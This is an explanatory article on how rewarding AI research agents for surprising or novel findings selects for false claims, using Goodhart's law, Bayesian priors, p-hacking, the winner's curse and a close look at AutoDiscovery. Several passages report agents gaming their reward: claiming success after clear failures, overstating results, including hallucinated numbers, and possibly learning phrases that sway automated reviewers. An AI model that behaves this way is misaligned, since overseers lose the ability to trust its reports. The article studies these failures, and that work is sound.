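# Rewarding AI research agents for interesting or novel findings: how it selects for false claims, and what to reward instead

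## What does it mean to reward a research agent for interesting findings?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, tests them with analyses or experiments, and reports the results with little human help. Most current ones combine a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to write both, with ordinary software that gives it data, runs its code and returns the output. Developers want these systems to find things worth knowing, so they need a way to score findings. The most readily available scores measure how surprising, novel or publishable a finding looks. A false finding can do well on all of these, so optimizing for a high score can fill an agent's output with claims that are exaggerated, selective or false.

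*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that runs the whole machine-learning research loop. It first drafts ideas, each with a note on why it is interesting and a plan for an experiment, and discards any that a literature search shows to be too close to existing work. It then writes the code, runs the experiment, keeps notes, plots the data and writes a paper in the usual conference format, which an automated reviewer grades. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a newer pipeline with roughly the same steps, plus a controller that runs several agents in parallel and checks their work against a rubric at each stage. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports on a laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden where language models and a robot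 called Eve run the loop with physical experiments on brewer's yeast.

### Where a reward can act

A developer can use a score to train a model. The model produces many outputs, the developer scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with research ideas in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They first trained one model to predict which of two papers had more citations. That model then compared pairs of ideas from a second model and picked a winner from each pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

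The same score can instead guide a search without changing the model. The AI Scientist tries many versions of an experiment as branches of a tree, and the best-performing version at the end of each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

The score can also be used at the end, to choose which outputs to keep. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, studied an agent that drafts 30 claims and then keeps 10 of them in a separate step. Yamada and colleagues did the selection themselves, picking the most promising outputs by hand at each stage before they submitted three of the system's papers to a conference workshop.

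Rewarding interesting findings can lead to more false claims even without training, if developers use the reward to choose which agents to keep. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated competing laboratories that never cheat. The laboratories differ in their methods, the ones that publish more get copied more, and positive results are easier to publish. Over time, the methods get worse and the share of false discoveries rises. The same logic applies when a developer keeps whichever version of a research agent writes the most exciting reports, even if neither the agent nor the developer intends to deceive.

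### Three substitutes for a good finding

People reward how a finding looks because its truth is hard to score. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) models the effort needed to verify a claim as *c*/κ, where *c* is the effort a check takes and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisively the check shows whether the claim is true. A long mathematical proof takes months to check, but the check is decisive. A simulation may take little effort to run, but if it leaves out the mechanism that matters, κ is low and *c*/κ can still be high. In the paper's model, the share of claims that are properly checked depends on how fast claims arrive, and research agents make them arrive faster. If claims arrive at four times the rate checkers can handle, a quarter are properly checked and reviewers judge the rest on appearances.

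Some problems come with a score, such as a program's running time, that an agent can work to improve. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, doubt that anyone can define such a reward for research in general. They see two natural substitutes, a benchmark score or the opinion of a language model acting as judge, but object that the discoveries agents make by optimizing for benchmarks tend not to carry over to other problems.

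Truth alone would be a poor reward, because an agent rewarded for each true statement could keep reporting obvious facts, such as that heavier cars burn more fuel. Yang and Shi describe the target as hypotheses that are both true and non-obvious. To reward non-obviousness, a developer needs a proxy, which is a measurable quantity rewarded in place of the thing wanted. Three proxies matter most here.

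Bayesian surprise measures how much evidence changes an observer's beliefs. The observer can be the agent's own language model, as in *AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025). If the model gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true before its own analysis and a 90% chance afterward, the surprise is large, whether the change came from a discovery or from a bug in the analysis.

Judged novelty is a person's or language model's rating of how new or unexpected an idea is. In one arm of Yang and Shi's experiments, a language model rated hypotheses from 1 to 10 for novelty and quality, and an optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions to raise that rating.

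Reviewer approval is the grade a finished paper gets, or a prediction of that grade. For example, The AI Scientist's automated reviewer combines five machine-written reviews into a decision to accept or reject. The citation forecasts of Tong and colleagues fall somewhere between reviewer approval and judged novelty, because they predict how a whole field will receive an untested idea.

Real systems combine several kinds of reward. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes the objective of a system like The AI Scientist as a weighted sum of a benchmark score, a novelty score for the idea, a score for the paper and a score for its reviews, minus the cost. Only the benchmark score depends directly on what happened in the experiment, and no term separately measures whether the findings are true.

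### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, more precisely define a Goodhart effect as what occurs when optimisation makes the statistical link between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

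Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The judge's score *M* is a proxy for an idea's real worth *G*, with *M* = *G* + error. An idea with a very high score probably has both high worth and a positive error. If worth and error both follow bell curves around zero with the same spread, the best estimate of an idea's worth is half its score, so an idea that scores 4 is worth about 2. Picking the top scorers still beats picking at random, but their scores tend to overstate their worth. Manheim and Garrabrant say this happens with every inexact measure.

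The damage from selecting on a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. When very large errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal), proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. For research, this suggests that a judge who is always slightly off does less damage than one who is nearly always right but occasionally makes a huge mistake, because strong selection favors the findings that the judge has most overrated.

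In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A new method that raises a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 82% may well be a real advance, and 84% would be a better one. A jump to 99.9% more likely means the test answers leaked into the training data. An agent that searches for the largest improvement will end up with results caused by such leaks.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone optimizes a proxy that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Careful researchers tend to run many extra checks and also tend to be right, so the number of checks predicts soundness. But an agent rewarded for each check will run more checks without becoming more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example about the length of a model's answers. Length may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long,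 but optimizing for length makes answers longer without making them better.

In adversarial Goodhart, a second party with its own goals deliberately manipulates the proxy. Smaldino and McElreath describe how some researchers showed that it is easy to manipulate the *h*-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. The researchers wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations of their own work and put them on a university server. Their scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically. A research agent would be doing much the same if it learned which phrases win over an automated reviewer and used them regardless of its results.

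Manheim and Garrabrant point out that regressional and extremal effects require only selection. A developer who only keeps the best-looking reports, without training anything, still gets both effects.

### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose an agent tests whether a new training trick makes a model more accurate. The *prior* is the probability that the trick works, as judged before the new evidence comes in. If one in ten such tricks works, a sensible prior is 10%.

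A *significance test* calculates how often chance alone would give a result at least as strong as the observed one if the trick did nothing. That frequency is the *p*-value, and by convention researchers call a result significant when its *p*-value is below .05. People often mistake the *p*-value for the probability that the claim is false, even when they have advanced statistical training, according to a review of 55 studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*.

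A *false positive* is a significant result where there is no effect. At the .05 threshold, a single test of a useless trick has a 5% chance of producing one. With four tests, which an agent can run in seconds, the chance of at least one rises to 18.5% (1 − .95⁴), as *The psychology of experimental psychologists* shows.

*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real effect. It is often low. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of power in the social and behavioural sciences and found an average of 0.24 for small effects, so these studies miss about three out of four real small effects. An agent's *precision* is the share of its reported claims that are true, and it depends on the prior and the power as well as the significance threshold.

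*Replication* means testing the same claim on new data. Repeating the same analysis on the same data checks only the calculations, and running a different analysis on the same data checks whether the result depends on one choice of method. *What is replication?* distinguishes these three checks, and cites six replication projects in the social and behavioural sciences in which 90 of 190 published claims replicated successfully.

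An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out true, so about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% should be true. *rTaste* (2026) tested current agents by having them forecast the outcomes of experiments they had designed. GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were too high, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave ones that were too low.

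### Four faults in a report

A report on the training trick can go wrong in four ways that are easy to confuse. It may be *false* because the trick does nothing and the agent got a significant result by luck in one honest test. It may be *overstated*, for example if the trick adds half a point of accuracy on one dataset and the agent claims a general improvement. It may be *cherry-picked*, for example if the agent tried twelve datasets and describes only the three where the trick helped. Or it may be *fabricated*, with a table of results that no experiment produced.

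*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which agents overstated their results. The agents reported success after clear failures, and the coding agent Claude Code called its work "the first ever paper" in a field regardless of what it had found.

Cherry-picking with significance tests is called *p*-hacking. Head, Holman and colleagues (2015), in *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science*, define it as collecting or selecting data or analyses until nonsignificant results become significant. An example in *Big little lies* is a researcher who runs five analyses, each with a different rule for removing outliers, and chooses which one to report based on the *p*-values. *Big little lies* limits the term to a single dataset and counts leaving whole studies unpublished as publication bias. For an agent that can go through a hundred datasets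 in an afternoon, that distinction matters less than whether its report discloses the other attempts.

Fabrication is hard to count. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test of an earlier version of The AI Scientist in which four of seven manuscripts contained "incorrect or hallucinated" numbers. That phrase covers both coding errors and invented numbers. In human science, intent would distinguish the two, though *Reproducibility of science* ends by questioning whether separating fraud from poor method is much help. A language model's intent is even harder to establish, so the practical test is whether a run produced the number.

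None of the other three faults determines whether a claim is true. A cherry-picked result can be correct, a fabricated one can be correct by luck, and a faultless procedure can produce a false claim. Different checks therefore catch different faults. Replication exposes false claims but doesn't catch a fabricated result that happens to be correct. An auditor with the agent's complete logs can spot the nine missing datasets or the experiment that never ran, but won't detect an honest false positive.

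## Why does selecting surprising results also select false ones?

A research agent that prefers unlikely hypotheses can be wrong most of the time, even if it reports every result exactly as its software returned it. Testing the same claim repeatedly makes this worse, and so does picking the finding with the highest score. These three effects have different causes and need different remedies.

### Long shots

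Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so the prior is 10%. Its tests have a power of 0.8, so they detect 80 of the 100 true hypotheses. At the conventional significance threshold of 0.05, they also give false positives for 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, which makes 45. Of the agent's 125 significant findings, 80, or 64%, are true.

With α for the significance threshold, the general formula is:

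chance that a significant finding is true = (power × prior) / (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

At the same power and threshold, 94% of positive results are true when the prior is 50%, and 14% are true when the prior is 1%. With a 1% prior, only 10 of the 1,000 hypotheses are true. The tests detect 8 of them and also produce about 50 false positives.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this argument famous. One of its examples is a study that tests 100,000 genetic variants for a link with schizophrenia when about ten of them really have one. With 60% power, a significant result raises the probability that a variant is one of the ten about twelvefold, from 0.01% to roughly 0.12%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) cite a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times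 replicated consistently. Publication bias and weak studies contributed to this poor record, along with low priors.

Suppose the agent tests 1,000 hypotheses at each of the three priors. It gets about 608 significant findings, and 80% of them are true. If a developer rewards surprise by keeping only the findings from the group with the lowest prior, about 58 remain, and 14% of those are true, even though the tests are the same.

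Low power makes the problem worse. At Smaldino and McElreath's average power of 0.24, the share of positive results that are true drops from 64% in the first example to 35%. But a reward for positive findings gives an agent little reason to increase the power of its studies. Campbell and Gustafson (2018), in *The world of research has gone berserk*, work through a case where one hypothesis in ten is true. Raising power from 55% to 85% takes more than twice the sample, but the share of studies with a positive result rises only from 10% to 13%. The share of those results that are true rises from 55% to about 65%. An agent with a fixed budget and a reward for each positive result would get more reward by running twice as many low-power studies.

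### Many tries at one claim

Suppose the agent tests one false claim 20 times, each time on fresh data. The chance that no test comes out significant is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. If the claim is true and each test has a power of 0.8, at least one significant result is practically certain.

An agent that reports only the successful test therefore changes both error rates in the formula. Power is now close to 1, and the false positive rate is 0.64 instead of 0.05. At a prior of 10%, the chance that the reported finding is true is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.64), or about 15%. With more tries, this chance falls towards the 10% prior, because a significant result is no evidence if the agent can always find one. Ioannidis derived this for separate teams working on the same question, but a single agent can now do all the teams' work in an afternoon.

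These numbers assume independent tests. Twenty analyses of one dataset are correlated because they share the same chance variation in the sample, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 20 analyses amount to about five independent tries, the false positive rate is 23% and the finding has a 33% chance of being true. Analyses that differ more amount to more independent tries. Swapping one outlier rule for another adds little, while moving to a new benchmark is close to a fresh try.

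Testing more hypotheses, once each, doesn't by itself lower the share of findings that are true. If each hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, an agent that tests 10,000 gets ten times as many false findings as one that tests 1,000, but also ten times as many true ones, so 64% of its findings are still true. That share falls if the agent runs out of good hypotheses and tests less plausible ones, or if it retries each hypothesis until a test comes out positive. Statisticians can correct for repeated tests, but only with an accurate count of the tries.

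Ioannidis also included a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but are reported as findings anyway. He had selective reporting and manipulated analyses in mind. For a research agent, *u* would also cover bugs and leaked test data. The table gives the chance that a reported finding is true, with a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of .05.

| Prior | One test, no bias | One test, *u* = 0.1 | Best of 20 independent tests |
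|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 61% |
| 10% | 64% | 39% | 15% |
| 1% | 14% | 5% | 2% |

Bias and retries reduce the reliability of positive results most when the hypothesis was unlikely to begin with, and rewarding surprise pushes the agent toward such hypotheses. After the same retries, a positive result leaves a hypothesis that started at 50% with a 61% chance of being true, but a positive result for an unlikely hypothesis is nearly worthless.

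### The winner's curse

Selection also distorts findings that aren't simply true or false, such as the size of an improvement. This distortion, called the winner's curse, is an example of the regressional Goodhart effect. If a finding's score is its true worth plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring finding of 100 scores about 3.5 on average but is worth only half that, about 1.8.

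If the standard deviation of the judge's error rises to 2, the top-scoring finding gets about 5.6, much more than before. But worth then accounts for only a fifth of the variation in scores, instead of half, so that finding is worth about 1.1, less than the one chosen with the less noisy judge.

For comparison, a finding picked at random is worth 0 on average, and a perfect judge would pick one worth 2.5. Widening the search to 1,000 findings still helps here. The original judge's top pick then scores about 4.6 and is worth 2.3, so both numbers rise, although the gap between them grows. A developer could handle errors like these by discounting every score.

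The optimizer's curse is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. If neighbouring options are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is only 0.07, because the best option is nearly always chosen. The original paper understated the figures for separations in between, giving 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a separation of one. An agent comparing fifty minor variants of a training recipe is probably choosing among options of nearly equal quality, where the shortfall is largest.

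A significance threshold has the same effect, because an estimate that happens to be high is more likely to pass. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the relative exaggeration gets worse as power falls. When a test has 80% power, meaning it detects the real effect 80% of the time, significant estimates are about 13% too high on average. At 17% power, they average about two and a half times the real effect.

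This can make replications fail even when the original claim was true. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated how often a finding with a *p*-value of .05 would be significant again, in the same direction, if someone repeated the study at the same size. Their estimates for experimental economics, psychology and experimental social science were between 10% and 25%. In economics, a finding would need an original *p*-value below .00006 to have an 80% chance, and only a sixth of the findings in their sample had one that low.

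For a just-significant result in experimental economics, Vu and Faridani estimate a 16% chance that the real effect is close to zero. A failed replication raises that chance only to 21%. They don't conclude that three-quarters or more of the findings are false, because most of the failures come from real effects that the first study overestimated. The winner's curse mainly produces overstatement, while outright false claims come more from low priors and repeated tries.

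### When a few errors are enormous

When errors follow a bell curve, an error five times the usual size almost never happens. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous errors do occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that error and worth are independent. They prove that if the tail of the error is heavy, and heavy enough compared with that of the worth, raising the bar for selection eventually brings the average worth of what passes back down to the overall average, as if the developer had picked at random. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and worth has no upper limit, raising the bar makes the average worth grow without limit.

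A very high score can come from an excellent finding or from a huge error. When errors have heavy tails, a huge error is so much more likely that the score no longer indicates how good the finding is.

Searching through more findings can make the winner worse, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that worth and error both have standard deviation 1, as they did for the 100 findings before, and that one finding in 100 also contains a bug that adds 10 points to its score. In a batch of 10, bugs are uncommon and the winner is worth about 1.0 on average. A batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one bug, and a finding with a bug then almost certainly wins. The winner's average worth falls to about 0.8, compared with 1.8 without bugs. Much larger batches would contain several findings with bugs to choose among, so the winner's worth would recover, but only because these bugs are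 all the same size. If bug sizes had a heavy tail, there would always be a chance of a bigger bug.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives a rough limit on how selective to be when errors are like this. If ρ is the correlation between score and worth, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. The limit is about half the candidates at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995, which few judges of research could come anywhere near.

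The paper also explains why the worst candidates can get the highest scores. A worthless finding clears a high bar only with a huge error, and when errors follow a power law, one that large tends to overshoot the bar by a wide margin. A good finding can clear the bar with a smaller error, so its score tends to land closer to it.

The analysis so far treats error as unrelated to worth, which is probably too optimistic. Sloppy analyses are less likely to be right, and their errors are also larger. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case where errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest where worth is lowest. Selection then drives worth to its minimum instead of its average. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even bell-curve errors can make selection worse than a random pick if the noise is greatest for the worst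 candidates.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for when the trouble starts. They consider correct and incorrect answers whose scores follow two bell curves, with the correct ones higher on average and the incorrect ones more spread out. The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one at a batch size of roughly

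exp(*d*² / 2*s*²)

where *d* is the gap between the two averages and *s* is the difference between the two standard deviations. If correct answers score 1 point higher with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. If incorrect ones have a standard deviation of 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. Research findings could plausibly follow this pattern, because the real size of an effect limits how good an honest result can look, and nothing similar limits a bug.

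So far the evidence from real scoring systems is fairly reassuring, except for code. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs trained to grade a language model's answers, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task. In six of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than the average answer, and all six involved writing code. In the worst case, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random. One of the six involved a model from the Starling family, which also includes one of Kwa and colleagues' light-tailed examples. That fits their warning that error and worth don't seem to be independent in practice. The exceptions are a concern for research agents because they get most of their findings by writing code.

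Theorists also differ on how quickly the problem appears in a finite search. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers a class of distributions, including some with moderately heavy tails, for which the best score in a batch of *n* grows no faster than a power of log *n*. It concludes that picking the best of *n* avoids the severe form of the problem. You et al. consider power-law tails, where the typical best score grows as a power of the number of tries. With a tail exponent of 3, going from 10 tries to 1,000 makes the typical best score about 4.6 times as large, while for a bell curve it roughly doubles. Theory alone can't settle which case applies to research agents, because that depends on how large the errors in their findings get.

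### Interesting or solid

Developers and editors rarely select on interest alone. They may also accept a dull finding because its evidence is solid, which can make the interesting findings they accept less likely to be solid than the dull ones. Suppose half of 100 findings are interesting, half are solid, and the two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations has 25 findings. An editor rejects the 25 that are neither interesting nor solid. Among the 75 that remain, all 25 dull findings are solid, but only 25 of the 50 interesting ones are. The editor's selection alone has created a correlation of −0.5 between interest and solidity.

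The effect can be stronger with graded scores. If interest and solidity follow independent bell curves and the editor keeps the top 10% of findings by their sum, the correlation between the two among the kept findings is about −0.7. The winner's curse comes from the same arithmetic with luck in place of interest, so luckier findings among the high scorers tend to have less worth.

The editor's selection produces this correlation without making any finding less reliable. In the first example, half the interesting findings were solid before the selection, and the same share are solid after it. But anyone who sees only the accepted findings could conclude that interesting claims are unreliable by nature. Letting interest make up for weak evidence does make the accepted findings less solid than they could have been. In the second example, they average 1.24 on solidity, while selecting the same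 number on solidity alone would have given 1.76.

### How much the argument proves

Surprising hypotheses are still worth testing. Campbell and Gustafson point out that long shots have undeniable benefits and that confirming what everyone already accepts has few. But a surprising claim needs more evidence to reach the same level of confidence. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, writes the formula in a form that makes this clear. The odds that a claim is true after a positive study are the odds before it multiplied by power / α. With a power of 0.8 and a threshold of .05, each significant result multiplies the odds by 16. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which become 16 to 99, or 14%. A second, independent significant result raises them to 256 to 99, or 72%.

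The second round also adds few tests. Only about 58 of the 1,000 long shots in the earlier example came out significant, so retesting them adds about 6% more tests. That leaves about 6 true findings and 2 or 3 false ones, so the agent's claims are now mostly true instead of mostly false. McElreath and Smaldino (2018), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a whole research community. With a 10% prior and good tests, one successful replication is enough to make most of the surviving claims true. With low power, more false positives and low priors, it can take four or more, because whatever made the first study unreliable also weakens the replications.

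The argument also assumes that surprising claims are less likely to be true. For a well-informed judge, that is close to what "surprising" means. But a judge that doesn't know the field may be surprised for reasons unrelated to a claim's prior probability, in which case rewarding surprise wouldn't select for improbable claims. Researchers need to measure whether a language model's novelty judgments correlate with falsehood, as Yang and Shi did with their judge-optimized hypotheses.

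Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that more claims are false than many people suspect, but object that Ioannidis's model makes studies look much less informative than they are. One problem is that a calculation with a threshold of .05 treats all significant results alike. If a test would detect an effect 80% of the time, a *p*-value of exactly .05 multiplies the odds that the effect is real by only about 2.4, while a *p*-value of .001 multiplies them by about 100. At a prior of 10%, the claim has a 21% chance of being true in the first case and a 92% chance in the second. Ioannidis (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Author's Reply*, answered that his equations work with any threshold, and that almost half the positive findings in recent observational studies had *p*-values between .01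 and .05. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reports another criticism, that his assumptions were too pessimistic, and questions dividing hypotheses into true and false when real effects come in every size. These objections affect estimates of how much of the literature is false, but a claim with a lower prior is still less likely to be true given the same evidence.

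More accurate tests weaken the argument. With a power of 0.95 and a significance threshold of 0.001, a significant result multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 950, so even a claim with a 1% prior has a 91% chance of being true. An agent that can easily run very large experiments might therefore seem to avoid the problem.

That only works if bias shrinks as well. According to Ioannidis's reply, even in studies with no statistical error, the chance that a finding is true can't exceed *R* / (*R* + *u*), where *R* is the prior odds and *u* is the bias term from before. If a tenth of the analyses that should have come out negative end up as findings, the limit is 53% for a 10% prior and 9% for a 1% prior. More data can't raise those figures. A research agent's rate of undetected bugs and selective choices therefore limits the reliability of its surprising claims more than the size of its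 experiments does.

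## What happens when an agent searches for whatever surprises it?

AutoDiscovery, the agent that Agarwal and colleagues built around Bayesian surprise, starts with a dataset and no research question. It writes a hypothesis, tests it with code and uses the result to decide what to test next. Ai2, the research institute that developed AutoDiscovery with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, says that an agent with no way to choose among leads either searches at random or follows the biases in its training data. The developers decided against having a language model rate how interesting each hypothesis is, because human scientists disagree too much about what is interesting for an automatic rating to be reliable. They used surprise instead because they could compute it, and they cite research linking it to scientific impact.

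### From answers to a score

Before each experiment, the system repeatedly asks a language model whether the hypothesis is true. The answers vary because the model picks its words partly at random. In the main experiments, GPT-4o answered 30 times. The system then runs the experiment, shows the model the results and asks another 30 times.

Two Beta distributions summarize the answers. Beta(*a*, *b*) is a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, which here are the possible probabilities that the data support the hypothesis. Its mean is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and it gets narrower as *a* and *b* grow. The system starts from a flat curve, Beta(1, 1), and adds 1 to *a* for each "true" and 1 to *b* for each "false". If the model answers *n* times in each round, with *k* "true" answers before the experiment and *m* after it, the two distributions are:

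before: Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*)

after: Beta(1 + *k* + *m*, 1 + (*n* − *k*) + (*n* − *m*))

The second distribution includes the answers from both rounds, so the earlier belief and the new result count equally. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of the "after" curve's height to the "before" curve's height, with each point weighted by the "after" curve, and it is zero when the curves are identical.

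Suppose the model answers "true" 9 times out of 10 before the experiment and 0 times out of 10 after it. The distribution changes from Beta(10, 2) to Beta(10, 12), so the mean falls from 0.83 to 0.45. The surprise is about 4.1 nats, the unit of information when it is measured with natural logarithms.

A change counts as a surprise only if the mean crosses 0.5 or lands exactly on it. In the original version of AutoDiscovery, the search then gets a reward of 1, however large the divergence. If the model had answered "true" 6 times before and 3 times after, the distributions would be Beta(7, 5) and Beta(10, 12). The divergence would be only 0.5 nats, but the reward would be the same.

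This makes hypotheses near the 0.5 line an easy source of reward. If the model answered at random in both rounds of 30, about 35% of hypotheses would count as surprises, so noise alone could keep producing them indefinitely. In a February 2026 revision, the developers replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in the mean. They also replaced the true-or-false question with a five-step scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

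Strong beliefs give little protection either. If all 30 answers are "true" before the experiment and all 30 are "false" after it, the mean is exactly 0.5 and the search is rewarded. One analysis can therefore overturn any belief, however well founded. Suppose a survey uses −9 to mark a missing income, and the agent's code treats −9 as a real income. If the model changes its answers because of the faulty result, the search gets the same reward as it would for a discovery.

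A researcher who gets a result that contradicts something well established will often suspect the code first. The language model seems less likely to do that. Agarwal and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, which it initially rated at 0.96. After they showed it 25 statements in favour and 25 against, its rating dropped to 0.51, close to neutral. Their formula, which adds the earlier answers back in, gave 0.74. This is an improvement, but the formula gives the same weight to a careful analysis and a broken one.

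### How the search follows surprise

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree and decides where to grow it with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each round has four steps:

1. The search moves down from the top of the tree to choose a hypothesis to build on.
2. A language model reads that hypothesis and the ones above it, with their results, and writes a new one.
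3. Other agents write the code, run it, analyse the output and review the experiment. The programming agent gets six attempts, and the reviewing agent can send the experiment back once.
4. The system adds the reward to the record of every hypothesis above the new one.

In the first step, the search compares branches by this score:

surprises per test in the branch + *C* × √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *N* is the number of tests under the parent, *n* is the number in the branch, and *C* sets how much the search favours branches it has rarely tried. With *C* = 1 and 50 tests under the parent, a branch with 15 surprises in 30 tests scores 1.01, while one with 4 in 10 scores 1.28. The search tries the second branch next, although a smaller share of its tests produced surprises.

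Because rewards travel up the tree, an error can lead to further tests. If the misread incomes produce one surprise, the search becomes more likely to write new hypotheses in that branch, and these will often use the same column. The instructions also encourage agents to build new variables out of old ones, fit complex models and look at subsets of the data, all of which make chance findings more likely. The search tests up to 500 hypotheses on one dataset. Agarwal and colleagues describe no correction for the number of tests, such as control of the false discovery rate, and no check of the findings on fresh data.

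The main danger may be false negatives rather than false positives. Agarwal and colleagues found that more surprises went from "supported" to "unsupported" than the other way, and a weak test can easily cause that change. Suppose the model thinks each of 100 hypotheses is probably true, and 80 of them are. With a power of 0.8 and a significance threshold of 0.05, 16 of the true hypotheses and 19 of the false ones give nonsignificant results. If the model treats a nonsignificant result as a refutation, 46% of its reversals are wrong. At Smaldino and McElreath's average power of 0.24, 76% are wrong.

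One of the paper's sample outputs shows how weak a test can be. A regression on 80 brain donors found no sign that education changes how cognitive scores relate to the stage of Alzheimer's disease (*p* = .98). But the confidence interval includes differences of up to about a third of a point per year of education per stage, in either direction. For four years of education and three stages, that is about four points on a 30-point test. AutoDiscovery's beliefs are about whether the dataset supports a hypothesis, so "unsupported" can be accurate here, but it is an error to read it as evidence that the effect doesn't exist.

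### What the original tests measured

Agarwal and colleagues ran AutoDiscovery on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. It did best on 17 of the datasets and found 5–29% more surprises than other search methods, which included writing each hypothesis independently, following a single line of thought, and always expanding the branch with the best record. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, AutoDiscovery's tree search no longer beat that last method. All these comparisons count surprises to the language model, so they measure how well the search collects its reward.

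The developers also had people rate 1,620 hypotheses, pooled from four datasets and found by searches with four different rewards. Three people with a master's or doctoral degree rated each hypothesis. Of the surprises found with Bayesian surprise as the reward, 67% also surprised the annotators. When the reward was a language model's direct answer to whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively.

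This large difference suggests that asking a model whether something is surprising is a poor way to find out. But Bayesian surprise had no such advantage on interest or usefulness. The annotators gave all four sets of hypotheses nearly the same average ratings for both (0.73 to 0.76 for interest and 0.78 to 0.80 for usefulness).

The 67% also depends on what the annotators did. The paper calls them domain experts, but they were screened for degrees in broad areas such as engineering and natural sciences, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. The success rate was 62–66% at each level of familiarity with the data, which is oddly always below the overall figure. The survey asked how strongly they believed each hypothesis, not how they reacted to the result. The measure of human surprise therefore seems to compare people's expectations with AutoDiscovery's own verdict. If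 so, a wrong verdict would count as a success whenever people had correctly expected the opposite.

In a separate check, two of the developers judged 175 of the experiments themselves, all from one dataset on body weight. They found that 98.6% were valid ways to test the hypothesis and that the agents had carried out 98.0% faithfully. According to the appendix, the developers saw the plan, the agent's written analysis and a summary of the agent's review. The main text also mentions code, but many coding errors wouldn't show up in the materials the appendix lists.

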